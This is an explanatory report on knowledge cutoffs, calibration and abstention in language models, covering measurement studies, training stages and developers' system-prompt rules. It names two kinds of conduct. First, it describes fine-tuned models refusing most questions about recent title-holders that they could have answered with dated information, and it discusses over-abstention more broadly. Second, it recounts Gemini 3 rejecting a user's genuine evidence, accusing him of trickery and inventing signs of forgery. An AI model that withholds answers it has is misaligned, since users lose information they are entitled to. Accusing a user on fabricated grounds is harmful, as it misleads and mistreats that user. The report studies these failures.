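# How training shapes whether language models disclose knowledge cutoffs and uncertainty

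## Knowledge cutoffs and the ways a model can admit its limits

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous collection of documents. Its developer stops collecting documents on some date, called the knowledge cutoff, but people use the model for months or years afterward. The developer can train it on newer text later, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMLagBench* that this is often impractical for a large model and can damage what it learned before. Most models therefore keep the same cutoff until a successor replaces them.

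An out-of-date answer looks the same as a current one. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need any intervention. The model answered from older American workplace standards, which had higher and less protective thresholds, and gave no indication that its information might be out of date. The European Union had set its biological limit at 15 micrograms in February 2024. A reader who knew that the model's information ended in late 2023 would have had a reason to look up the limit. Whether a model gives its cutoff date, or any other warning, depends on how its developer trained it.

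### What each stage of training teaches

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. The model picks up most of its facts this way, over trillions of tokens. Pre-training adjusts the model to predict what people wrote, regardless of whether it was true or candid, and gives a page from 2016 the same weight as a page from last month.

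Most developers don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the whole process for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of material chosen for mathematics, code and general question answering, and finally training on 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions as if completing a quiz. The Olmo team also included some instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, which slightly blurs the line between a base model and an assistant.

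Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train the model to predict that response token by token, as in pre-training. The model learns to imitate these responses, so it learns to write sentences like "I don't know" or "my training data ends in June 2025" if the examples include them, and to answer confidently if every example does.

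Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses rather than on examples to imitate. In the classic version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats as a statistical problem, people compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Under both methods, the model learns to give the kinds of responses people preferred, so it keeps including caveats only to the extent that those people liked them.

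The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as replacing the reward model with a fixed set of rules. For example, a program might compare the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution and give a reward if they match. The reward now depends on whether the answer is correct, but in the simplest version "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer.

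This order is a convention. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers have studied some stages far more than others. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on declining to answer for *Know Your Limits* and found none on pre-training.

### Three dates under one name

People use "knowledge cutoff" for three different dates. The stated cutoff is the date the developer says the training data ends. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. The measured cutoff is the date after which the model's accuracy on facts with known dates falls sharply in tests.

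*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stated cutoff describes the training data, not how much of it the model retained. Anthropic addresses this by publishing two dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, while a comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) offers the model's release date as a firmer bound than a stated cutoff. Information from after the release can reach the model only if the operator adds it, for instance through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

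A model generates its self-reported cutoff like any other answer, without looking anything up, but the date can be correct. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gives October 2023, the date in OpenAI's documentation, and denies knowledge of events from November 2023 onward.

Researchers usually measure a model's cutoff by asking about many facts with known dates and looking for the point where the answers go wrong. Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions from news reports from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. They chose questions whose answers were hard to predict beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model grades each reply from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and a statistical routine searches the grades, in date order, for sudden drops. The team counts refusals separately because a model may decline to discuss events its training data covered.

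Qian and colleagues ask models multiple-choice questions about American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They place the cutoff at the last quarter in which smoothed accuracy stays above the midpoint between the model's 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. For a model that got 75% right in those years, with chance at 27%, the midpoint would be 51%. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a method that requires no questions. Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues gave models successive dated versions of the same documents and recorded perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity starts to rise where the familiar versions end.

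Each method tests different material and uses its own criterion for where the cutoff falls, so one model can have several measured cutoffs. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its measured cutoff is about October 2023 on the news questions and mid-2021 on the financial ones.

### Two kinds of ignorance

A fact can be missing from a model's answers because it postdates the training data or because the model did not retain it from that data. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* covers both cases when it calls model knowledge thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

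Some facts that postdate a model's training data concern events nobody had heard of at the cutoff. A greater risk comes from questions whose correct answer has changed since then. A model that repeats the old one gives a stale answer. It may recall that answer very well, so checking the strength of its memory will not reveal the error. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) used a set of time-dependent questions in which 48% of the answers changed between 2018 and 2021.

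*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes two other reasons a model may fail to retain facts. Ordinary training ignores the dates of documents, so if one document says LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and another says he plays for the Lakers, the model can end up with low confidence in either team. The web also has fewer old pages than recent ones, so a model may never memorize facts that were true only in a thinly documented period. The losses can be large. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available parameters, averaged 0.72 out of 2 on Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events *before* its measured cutoff.

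The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model with a correct cutoff and today's date can flag questions about recent events by comparing dates, however good or bad its memory. Comparing dates doesn't help with facts the model didn't learn reliably in training. For those, it needs to estimate whether it is recalling an answer or guessing. Wen and colleagues accordingly list separate test sets, some on current events and the 2023 elections, others on obscure people and places.

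### Four forms of disclosure

Suppose a model's data ends in June 2025, and in September 2026 someone asks who chairs the national rail regulator. (The regulator and its chair, Maria Lindqvist, are inventions.) The model could disclose its limits in any of these ways:

| Form of disclosure | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Naming the cutoff | "Maria Lindqvist was chair as of June 2025, when my training data ends." |
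| Hedging in words | "I think it's Maria Lindqvist, but that may have changed." |
| Giving a numerical confidence | "Maria Lindqvist. I'm about 70% confident." |
| Abstaining | "I don't know who holds the post now." |

The date gives the reader the most usable information. Someone who remembers a reshuffle in the spring of 2026 can discard the answer at once, and someone who needs certainty knows which months to check. From the hedge, the reader learns that the answer may have changed, but not how likely that is. A number gives that likelihood, if the reader can trust it, but doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the passage of time or from a weak memory. Wen and colleagues also report that the confidence models express in words or figures tends to be too high. Abstaining avoids a false statement but withholds a name that may well be right.

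In the narrow sense, abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or cannot know. Researchers often define it more broadly. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum and use "partial abstention" for replies that both decline and answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats as abstentions. Another language model judges each reply, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. A high abstention score on the benchmark can therefore include some replies that a stricter reader would call hedged answers. Wen and colleagues also cover refusals on safety grounds, but these are a separate matter, because a model that declines to explain how to build a bomb does not disclose what it knows.

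### Calibration, precision and recall

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at other confidence levels. A model can be well calibrated without being knowledgeable. If it gets a third of its answers right and attaches a confidence of one third to each, it is perfectly calibrated.

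Zhang and Choi measure the shortfall with expected calibration error. They sort the answers by confidence, divide them into ten equal groups, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero. Their results show that the passage of time alone worsens calibration. They trained a question-answering system built on T5, an older Google model, on the correct answers of 2018. Its error was 0.13 against those answers and 0.26 against the answers of 2021. Accuracy had fallen from 36% to 17%, and the system had no way to lower its confidence to match. When the researchers set confidence to zero for every answer they knew had changed, the error dropped to 0.12.

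Measures of abstention start from a count. The figures here are invented for 100 questions, of which the model should answer 60 and decline 40. The layout follows Wen and colleagues.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer (60) | 45 | 9 | 6 |
| Should abstain (40) | – | 16 | 24 |

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. Abstention recall, as Kirichenko and colleagues use it, is the share of should-abstain questions on which the model abstained, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. Judging a model requires both, since one that declined every question would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40%.

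Wen and colleagues include the 9 wrong answers in the top row in the denominator of recall, because they think the model should have declined to answer those questions too. Under this definition, the same counts give a recall of 24 out of 49, or 49%. Published recall figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

The 6 abstentions in the top row give an over-abstention rate of 6 out of 60, or 10%. Strictly, over-abstention means declining a question the model could have answered correctly, and the table doesn't show how many of the 6 meet that definition. To find out, someone would have to ask the model those questions again and insist on an answer.

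Questions are harder to classify this way when their answers can go out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues draw some of their questions from FreshQA, a set about changing facts, and count a question as one to abstain on if its correct answer has changed since the latest cutoff. By that rule, whether the model should abstain on the rail regulator question depends on whether Lindqvist has left, which the model cannot have seen and can only estimate.

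### An illustration: is she still in office?

The odds are easy to work out under one simplifying assumption. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the post changes hands every 4 years on average and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance of a change in any short period is then the length of the period, in years, divided by 4. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each successive period without a change gives an exponential curve. Fifteen months is 1.25 years, so the chance that the holder known at the cutoff is still there is

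exp(−1.25/4) = exp(−0.3125) ≈ 0.73.

The name in the training data has about a 73% chance of being right. That chance falls to 50% after roughly 2.8 years and to 37% after 4. These figures assume that the model recalls the name correctly. If it has only a 90% chance of doing so, the original 73% drops to about 66%, the product of the two probabilities.

When a model's answer has a 73% chance of being correct, abstaining would withhold a correct answer nearly three times in four. Giving only the name would mislead the reader the rest of the time, since the reader couldn't tell from the reply whether the name was right. The model should therefore include the date of its information even when it is probably right.

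Turnover in real offices seldom happens at a constant rate. If voters fill the post every four years and no election fell within the fifteen months, the holder is almost certainly still there, barring death or resignation, but the chance is close to zero if an election did fall in that window and the holder had reached a term limit. The average tenure can be four years in both cases. Dhingra and colleagues note that sporting events also follow regular schedules, with the football World Cup held every four years and the NBA championship every year.

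A constant rate also doesn't account for how long someone has already been in office. Zhang and Choi start from a cruder rule, which lowers confidence once the time since training exceeds how long the fact is expected to stay true. Fifteen months is well short of four years, so that rule would not lower confidence in the answer. They acknowledge that it would be better to count from the day the fact became true. If Lindqvist had taken office three years before the cutoff, a four-year term would have ended three months before the question.

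The formula also needs a decay rate, which varies by type of content. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports that on Wikipedia, the median shelf life is 3,740 days for structured fields such as chemical formulas and 46 days for the most volatile type of content. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) keeps the exponential formula but gives each class of question its own half-life, as short as 30 seconds for live traffic and weather. Whatever the rate, the calculation needs the date the data ends and the date of the question, and a model has no built-in calendar that gives either.

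## Where a model's sense of its own date comes from

A model can get the date only from text, which includes its pre-training documents, its fine-tuning examples, and the system prompt. These sources can imply different dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University, 2026) measured how each one affects the year a model treats as current. The study concentrated on two small versions of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of Ai2's open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

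The paper concerns the year a model treats as the present, which is distinct from the cutoff it reports. A model could correctly report that its data ends in 2023 and that the current year is 2026. But when the prompt gave no date, the fine-tuned models placed the present within about a year of the end of their training data.

### The year implied by verb tense

The first test uses verb tense to infer which year a model treats as the present. The researchers give the model the words "In 1960 there" and record the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Since 1960 is in the past, "was" or "were" should be most probable. After "In 2040 there", the model should favour "is", "are" or "will". The researchers repeat this for successive years, comparing the total probability of the two past forms with that of the other three. The tense-implied year is the first year for which the past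 forms are less probable.

Across 13 base models, the year implied by the model's use of tense missed the end of the pre-training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. The perplexity method of Cheng, Marone and colleagues missed by 2.71 years on the same models. Eight of the 13 tense-based estimates were a year or two early and only one was late, probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so any collection of text contains relatively little about its own last months. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") cut the average error to nine months, but for the larger OLMo 2 model it gave January 2029, five years too late.

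The year implied by a model's verb tenses comes from its pre-training text. Ai2 pre-trained OLMo 2 first on a large collection of general web pages and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. Between the two stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The researchers also sampled both collections and counted the verbs that followed the exact words "In [year] there". Those counts alone implied 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second.

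The pattern depends on the prompt giving the year as a number. When the researchers replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense throughout, even for events after their training data ended. To get the tense right, a model would have had to recall that those Games were due in 2026 and compare that year with the present.

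Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for where in the 7-billion-parameter model the year determines the tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years, copied one small component of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the verb changed to match. A single direction in that activity, at the last token of the year, controlled the tense through much of the network (layers 4 to 22), while a randomly chosen direction did not. The model seems to look up whether a year is past much as it looks up a fact about a person or a city.

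### The year a model states when asked

In the second test, models state the current year directly. Base models complete sentences such as "Today, the year is", and fine-tuned models answer questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" A model's declared year is its average answer over ten prompts.

After pre-training, the OLMo 2 models did not consistently give the same year. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and it gave its chosen years a probability of only about 6%. The larger model's answers averaged 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 on every prompt, and the probability rose to 60% in the smaller model and 53% in the larger. Later preference optimisation and reinforcement learning changed the year very little.

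Fine-tuning might do this by teaching the model to answer questions or by supplying the year. The original result doesn't show which, because 2023 was both the last year of the pre-training data and the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model again on altered examples. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the set. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19%. A control model fine-tuned on the unaltered examples answered 2023 with a probability of 48%. Practice at answering questions was enough to make the answers consistent, but the model needed the years in the examples to reach 2023.

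Next they kept all the examples and shifted every four-digit number in them, including the years, by a fixed amount. They did this eight times, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The table compares those results with a second approach, in which they left the years unchanged, fine-tuned the model with a dated system prompt, and then changed the date in that prompt.

| Target year | Shifted examples: declared year | Shifted examples: tense-implied year | System prompt: declared year | System prompt: tense-implied year |
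|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2023 |

With shifted examples, the year the model declared matched seven of the eight targets and was one year off the other. The year implied by its verb tenses matched only the 2029 target. It moved part of the way toward 2041 and 2058, but stayed near 2020 for every target before 2029 and for 2223.

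The year a model gives as the current one follows its fine-tuning examples so closely that a developer could easily set it by accident. Suppose a company pre-trains a new model on text up to 2025 but reuses fine-tuning examples it wrote in 2023. The model would probably give 2023 as the current year.

### Putting the date in the system prompt

Changing a line in the system prompt takes much less work than fine-tuning. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model declared matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%, or about six cases, and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

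This small model had to be trained to use the date in its system prompt. The control, which was fine-tuned without dated system prompts, stated the right year in 50.7% of cases and was off by almost seven years on average. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model stated the right year every time after ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers then tested nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. Three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, stated the prompted year every time. Their tense-implied years matched it in 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of cases, the last being the highest for any model. Larger models were not always better, even at stating the year. Gemma 3 stated the prompted year in 98.6% of cases with 12 billion parameters but in only 29.6% with 27 billion.

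Editing the model's parameters directly produced the same split. An edit aimed at the declared year moved it to each of the eight target years but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. A different edit brought the tense-implied year to within six years of every target, while the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023. When the researchers looked for the internal source of the declared year, they found that the parts of the network that mattered changed with the prompt's wording, which may explain the split. For example, "Date today:" and "What is the current year?" appeared to draw on different parts.

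A model can therefore give today's date correctly and still write about last year in the future tense. The paper does not test whether the year implied by the model's tense affects its answers about officeholders, prices or laws, so it is unclear whether this mismatch makes those answers less accurate. The declared year is more useful for disclosure than the year implied by tense, because a model can compare the declared year with its cutoff in words.

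### Asking for the most recent event

Another experiment in the paper used questions closer to those people ask. The researchers chose 18 facts that change fairly regularly, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics, the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and the most recently appointed British prime minister. They worded each question in three ways and tested both sizes of OLMo 2 before and after supervised fine-tuning. An answer counted as current if it was correct when the training data ended in 2023, so the models were not penalized for missing later news.

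The base models never refused to answer. They gave a real but older answer to 81% of the prompts, a current answer to 4%, and an answer that had never been true to 15%. For instance, a model that names PyeongChang gives an answer that went out of date in 2022, when Beijing held the Winter Games. The base models' answers were outdated even relative to their own training data.

After fine-tuning, the models refused 54% of the prompts, invented answers fell to 5%, and the share of current answers rose to 25%. Fine-tuning evidently taught these models to decline questions about the latest holder of a title, though the paper does not trace the refusals to particular examples. Refusing is partly justified because a model can't determine which World Cup is the most recent without today's date. But the data contained the answer as of 2023, and "Qatar, as of 2023" would have been more informative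 than a refusal. The researchers did not press the models for an answer, so it is unknown how many of the refusals were over-abstentions.

These percentages are based on 18 facts and two small models from one family, and the researchers graded every reply by hand. The prompts also differed, since base models had to finish a sentence such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", while fine-tuned models answered a question. The natural way to finish such a sentence is with a name, so some of the gap in refusals probably comes from the prompts.

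### Why a model may deny later events

The assumption that today is the cutoff date does little harm while a conversation stays on older subjects, but it causes trouble when a user mentions something more recent. The event then seems to be in the future, so the model may conclude that the user's report is fiction, an error or a trick.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18 reports that the model kept responding that it was still 2024, the last year its pre-training data covered. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, he wrote, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its replies accused him of using generative AI to produce his evidence and listed supposed signs of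 fakery in genuine Wikipedia entries.

Karpathy then noticed he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model retrieved the same headlines and replied that its "internal clock was wrong", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

A bad starting assumption can outweigh good evidence. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the year is 2025, and otherwise takes it to be 2024. A user then produces an article dated 2025. If the year is 2025, such articles are certain to exist. If it is 2024, suppose there is a 5% chance that the user would forge one. The article is then 20 times as likely in 2025 as in 2024, which raises the odds of 2025 from 1:999 to 20:999. The model should still put the probability of 2025 at only about 2% and regard the article as a probable forgery. More articles from the same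 user add little, because someone willing to forge one might well forge ten. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't necessarily do this calculation, but its replies can follow the same logic.

Search results are stronger evidence than articles the user supplies, because the user doesn't control them. If the chance of a fake search result were 1 in 100,000, a single result would raise the probability that the year is 2025 to about 99%. Correcting the model's starting assumption works just as well. A model that started with a 90% probability that its cutoff had passed would reach more than 99% after the user's first article.

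That second assumption is much closer to the truth. Developers need months to train and test a model after they stop collecting text, so the assumption that today is the cutoff date is already wrong at release and becomes more wrong each month. The OLMo 2 results suggest that models learn this false assumption because their examples come from about the same period as their data. Google has not published enough about Gemini 3 to show whether the same thing happened there. Karpathy's explanation, that the model had no data from 2025, accounts for its lack of information about that year's events but not for its confidence that the year was 2024. The OLMo 2 base models also lacked later data, yet they did not strongly favor any date.

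A model's older knowledge can make it more likely to deny newer facts. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 included a statement that Donald Trump was the current president and was inaugurated in January 2025. He explains that without it, the model would deny that Trump was president, because it had an earlier cutoff and had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs to January 2026.

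### Could old chatbot transcripts be to blame?

Some models report a cutoff that doesn't match their training data. One popular explanation is that they repeat what older chatbots said. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have posted many of its conversations online, including statements that its knowledge ended in September 2021. A later model pre-trained on those pages could learn to repeat that statement, including the date. Developers also sometimes use an existing model to help write fine-tuning examples, which could teach the new model the existing model's cutoff.

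This remains a hypothesis. The shifted-years experiment gives some support to its fine-tuning half, since the dates in the examples can determine the date a model gives. But van Adrichem and colleagues asked their models for the current year, not a cutoff, and did not study chatbot transcripts. A direct test would remove every statement about a cutoff from the training text and check whether the model's self-reported cutoff changed.

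Copying from old transcripts would tend to make a model's stated cutoff too early, but in at least one case from 2023 the stated dates were too late. That October, ZDNET's *ChatGPT seems to be confused about when its knowledge ends* reported that ChatGPT gave January 2022 as its cutoff but could not answer questions about December 2021, which it said came after January 2022. ChatGPT told other users that its cutoff was September 2023, again without the knowledge to match. ZDNET could not establish the cause.

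A simpler explanation is that nobody taught the model its cutoff date. Metehan (2026), in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, reports that Qwen's maintainers call self-reported cutoffs unreliable because they don't train their models to identify themselves. This is a second-hand account on a marketing blog, but it fits how OLMo 2 behaved before fine-tuning, when its answer depended largely on the wording of the question.

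### What developers tell their models to disclose

Developers can also give a model written rules about its limits. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* as its formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, along with a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 edition and their levels of authority. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, a default that developers and users can override, so a company can ask for short answers without caveats. "Do not lie" has authority one level higher.

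Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including their instructions about knowledge cutoffs. *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026. Anthropic instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone on the current date, which the software fills in automatically. The model therefore has both dates it needs to work out how old its information is.

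According to the same paragraph, when a user asks about a current officeholder, Claude should name the last one it knows of, add that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event from after the cutoff and Claude can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny that the event happened. If Gemini 3 had followed that rule, it would have told Karpathy it didn't know instead of accusing him. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has the same wording, with a cutoff of January 2026.

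Anthropic also tries to limit the number of caveats. Claude should mention its cutoff "only when relevant", but the same paragraph ends with an instruction to mention it wherever newer information could have superseded what Claude knows. That could apply to almost any question about a living person, a product or a law, so Claude has to judge when its cutoff is relevant.

For a few events, Anthropic tells the model what happened in addition to giving it the general rule. In a notice in the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic explains that it suspended two other Claude models in June 2026 to comply with American export controls, and restored them on July 1. It states that the notice is Opus 5's only source of information about this, and instructs the model not to deny that the suspension happened. The notice works like the earlier sentence about Trump. A developer can write such notices only for events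 it expects users to ask about, so the model must rely on the general rule for everything else.

Another line in the prompt warns that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message may give a different cutoff and still be accurate. Without that warning, a model might adopt that cutoff or treat it as a mistake.

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes only one version of the system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, while other chats use private versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules missing from its published prompt. He also observed that the current date appears only once, near the end. He thinks this makes sense for caching, in which a provider saves its processing of a prompt's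 opening and reuses it as long as that text stays the same. If the date were near the top, the provider would have to reprocess everything after it whenever the date changed.

Anthropic's prompt updates don't apply to the Claude API, the service that lets other companies build the model into their own software, so developers who want the model to have today's date must generally supply it themselves. Some developers don't want a date in the prompt. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, users complain that the company inserts one into API prompts without being asked, though this claim doesn't come from OpenAI itself. Because the date changes daily, a developer who repeats a test a week later would be running it on a slightly different prompt.

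A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests putting the lesson into training instead, through a document on what it is like to be an AI model, comparable to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. It would explain that the model's knowledge will one day be months old and that search results will come as a surprise. The commenter also suggests training small add-ons for different periods and applying a new one each month. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that such add-ons could keep the declared year current but would do less for the tense-implied year. A new date also would not give the model the news it had missed.

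## How well stated limits match what models know

A stated cutoff date is only useful if it matches what the model can recall. If the date is too late, people rely on the model for facts it was never trained on. A date that is too early makes them look up facts the model could have supplied, which wastes time but seldom does harm. Even an accurate cutoff can mislead people if little of the training data comes from around that date.

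### Old pages in new crawls

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues compared models' stated cutoffs with the text the models had learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. They discarded the most extreme readings, averaged the rest for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's cutoff for Wikipedia.

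The method gave the expected date for three models trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile includes three repeats of a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and all three models had their lowest perplexity around that month. RedPajama's developers included a copy from March 2023, but that model's perplexity was lowest in mid-2019.

The main reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages. Most developers draw on CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier and never updated. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

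Developers run deduplication software to remove repeated text, but it missed many of these copies. In one collection, it kept two copies of a document because their spacing differed. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included near-copies of its articles from elsewhere. Successful deduplication can also make a model's cutoff earlier. Cheng and colleagues measured an earlier cutoff for a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile than for the original model. The deduplicated version had lost the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia. Unless a developer deliberately repeats the newest version of a page, the older versions can outnumber it.

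Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the wording of a text, so a model may have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 version of an article and still have learned facts that editors added in 2023. The method finds the period most of the training text comes from, which can be well before the date of the latest text. This may be why it was less accurate than the verb-tense test in van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison. The method also requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. Marone told Ai2 that the team had tried it on some closed models but couldn't verify the results without the models' training data.

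### Where knowledge of the news runs out

Asking questions avoids both problems. The routine that Pęzik and colleagues run on the graded answers to their news questions, called PELT, divides the scores into segments and picks the division that minimises

(variation of scores around each segment's average) + (penalty × number of breaks).

The routine adds a break, called a change point, only if it accounts for enough variation to outweigh its penalty, so short runs of bad answers don't produce one. A model can have several change points or none. The grading model's scores agreed closely with those of two human graders on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

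The table gives results for ten models. The measured cutoff is the last change point, and the refusal rate covers the questions after it.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured cutoff | Refusals after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Sep 2023 | 96% |
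| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025 version) | None | Sep 2023 | Jul 2024 | 93% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct or Nov 2023 | Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Jan 2025 | 67% |
| Grok-3 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Jul 2023 | 28% |

Self-reported cutoffs were usually earlier than the ones developers stated. Pęzik and colleagues list both dates for 23 models. The two match for six models, four of them Llama models, and the self-reported date is earlier for the other 17.

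The two GPT-OSS models were furthest off. They gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model. OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, also gave September 2021, although its last change point was in January 2023. This fits the idea that models repeat dates from old chatbot transcripts, but doesn't prove it.

Grok-4's refusals did not follow the cutoff it reported. It gave a date in late 2023 but answered questions about 2024 events well until November, averaging 1.67 out of 2. For later events, its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. If it had compared each event with its reported cutoff, it would have started refusing a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3 shows a similar mismatch. Many questions also gave the models no date to compare, because they asked for the date itself, as in "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" The refusals seem to depend more on whether the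 model recalls the event than on its reported cutoff.

Refusals can also create a change point by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before its last change point, while its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If refusals scored zero, its answers averaged about 1.75 both before and after (1.25 ÷ 0.713 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532), so the overall score fell because the model answered fewer questions, not because its answers were less accurate. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained the model mainly on text up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of later material. The scores can't show whether the model would have answered the refused questions correctly.

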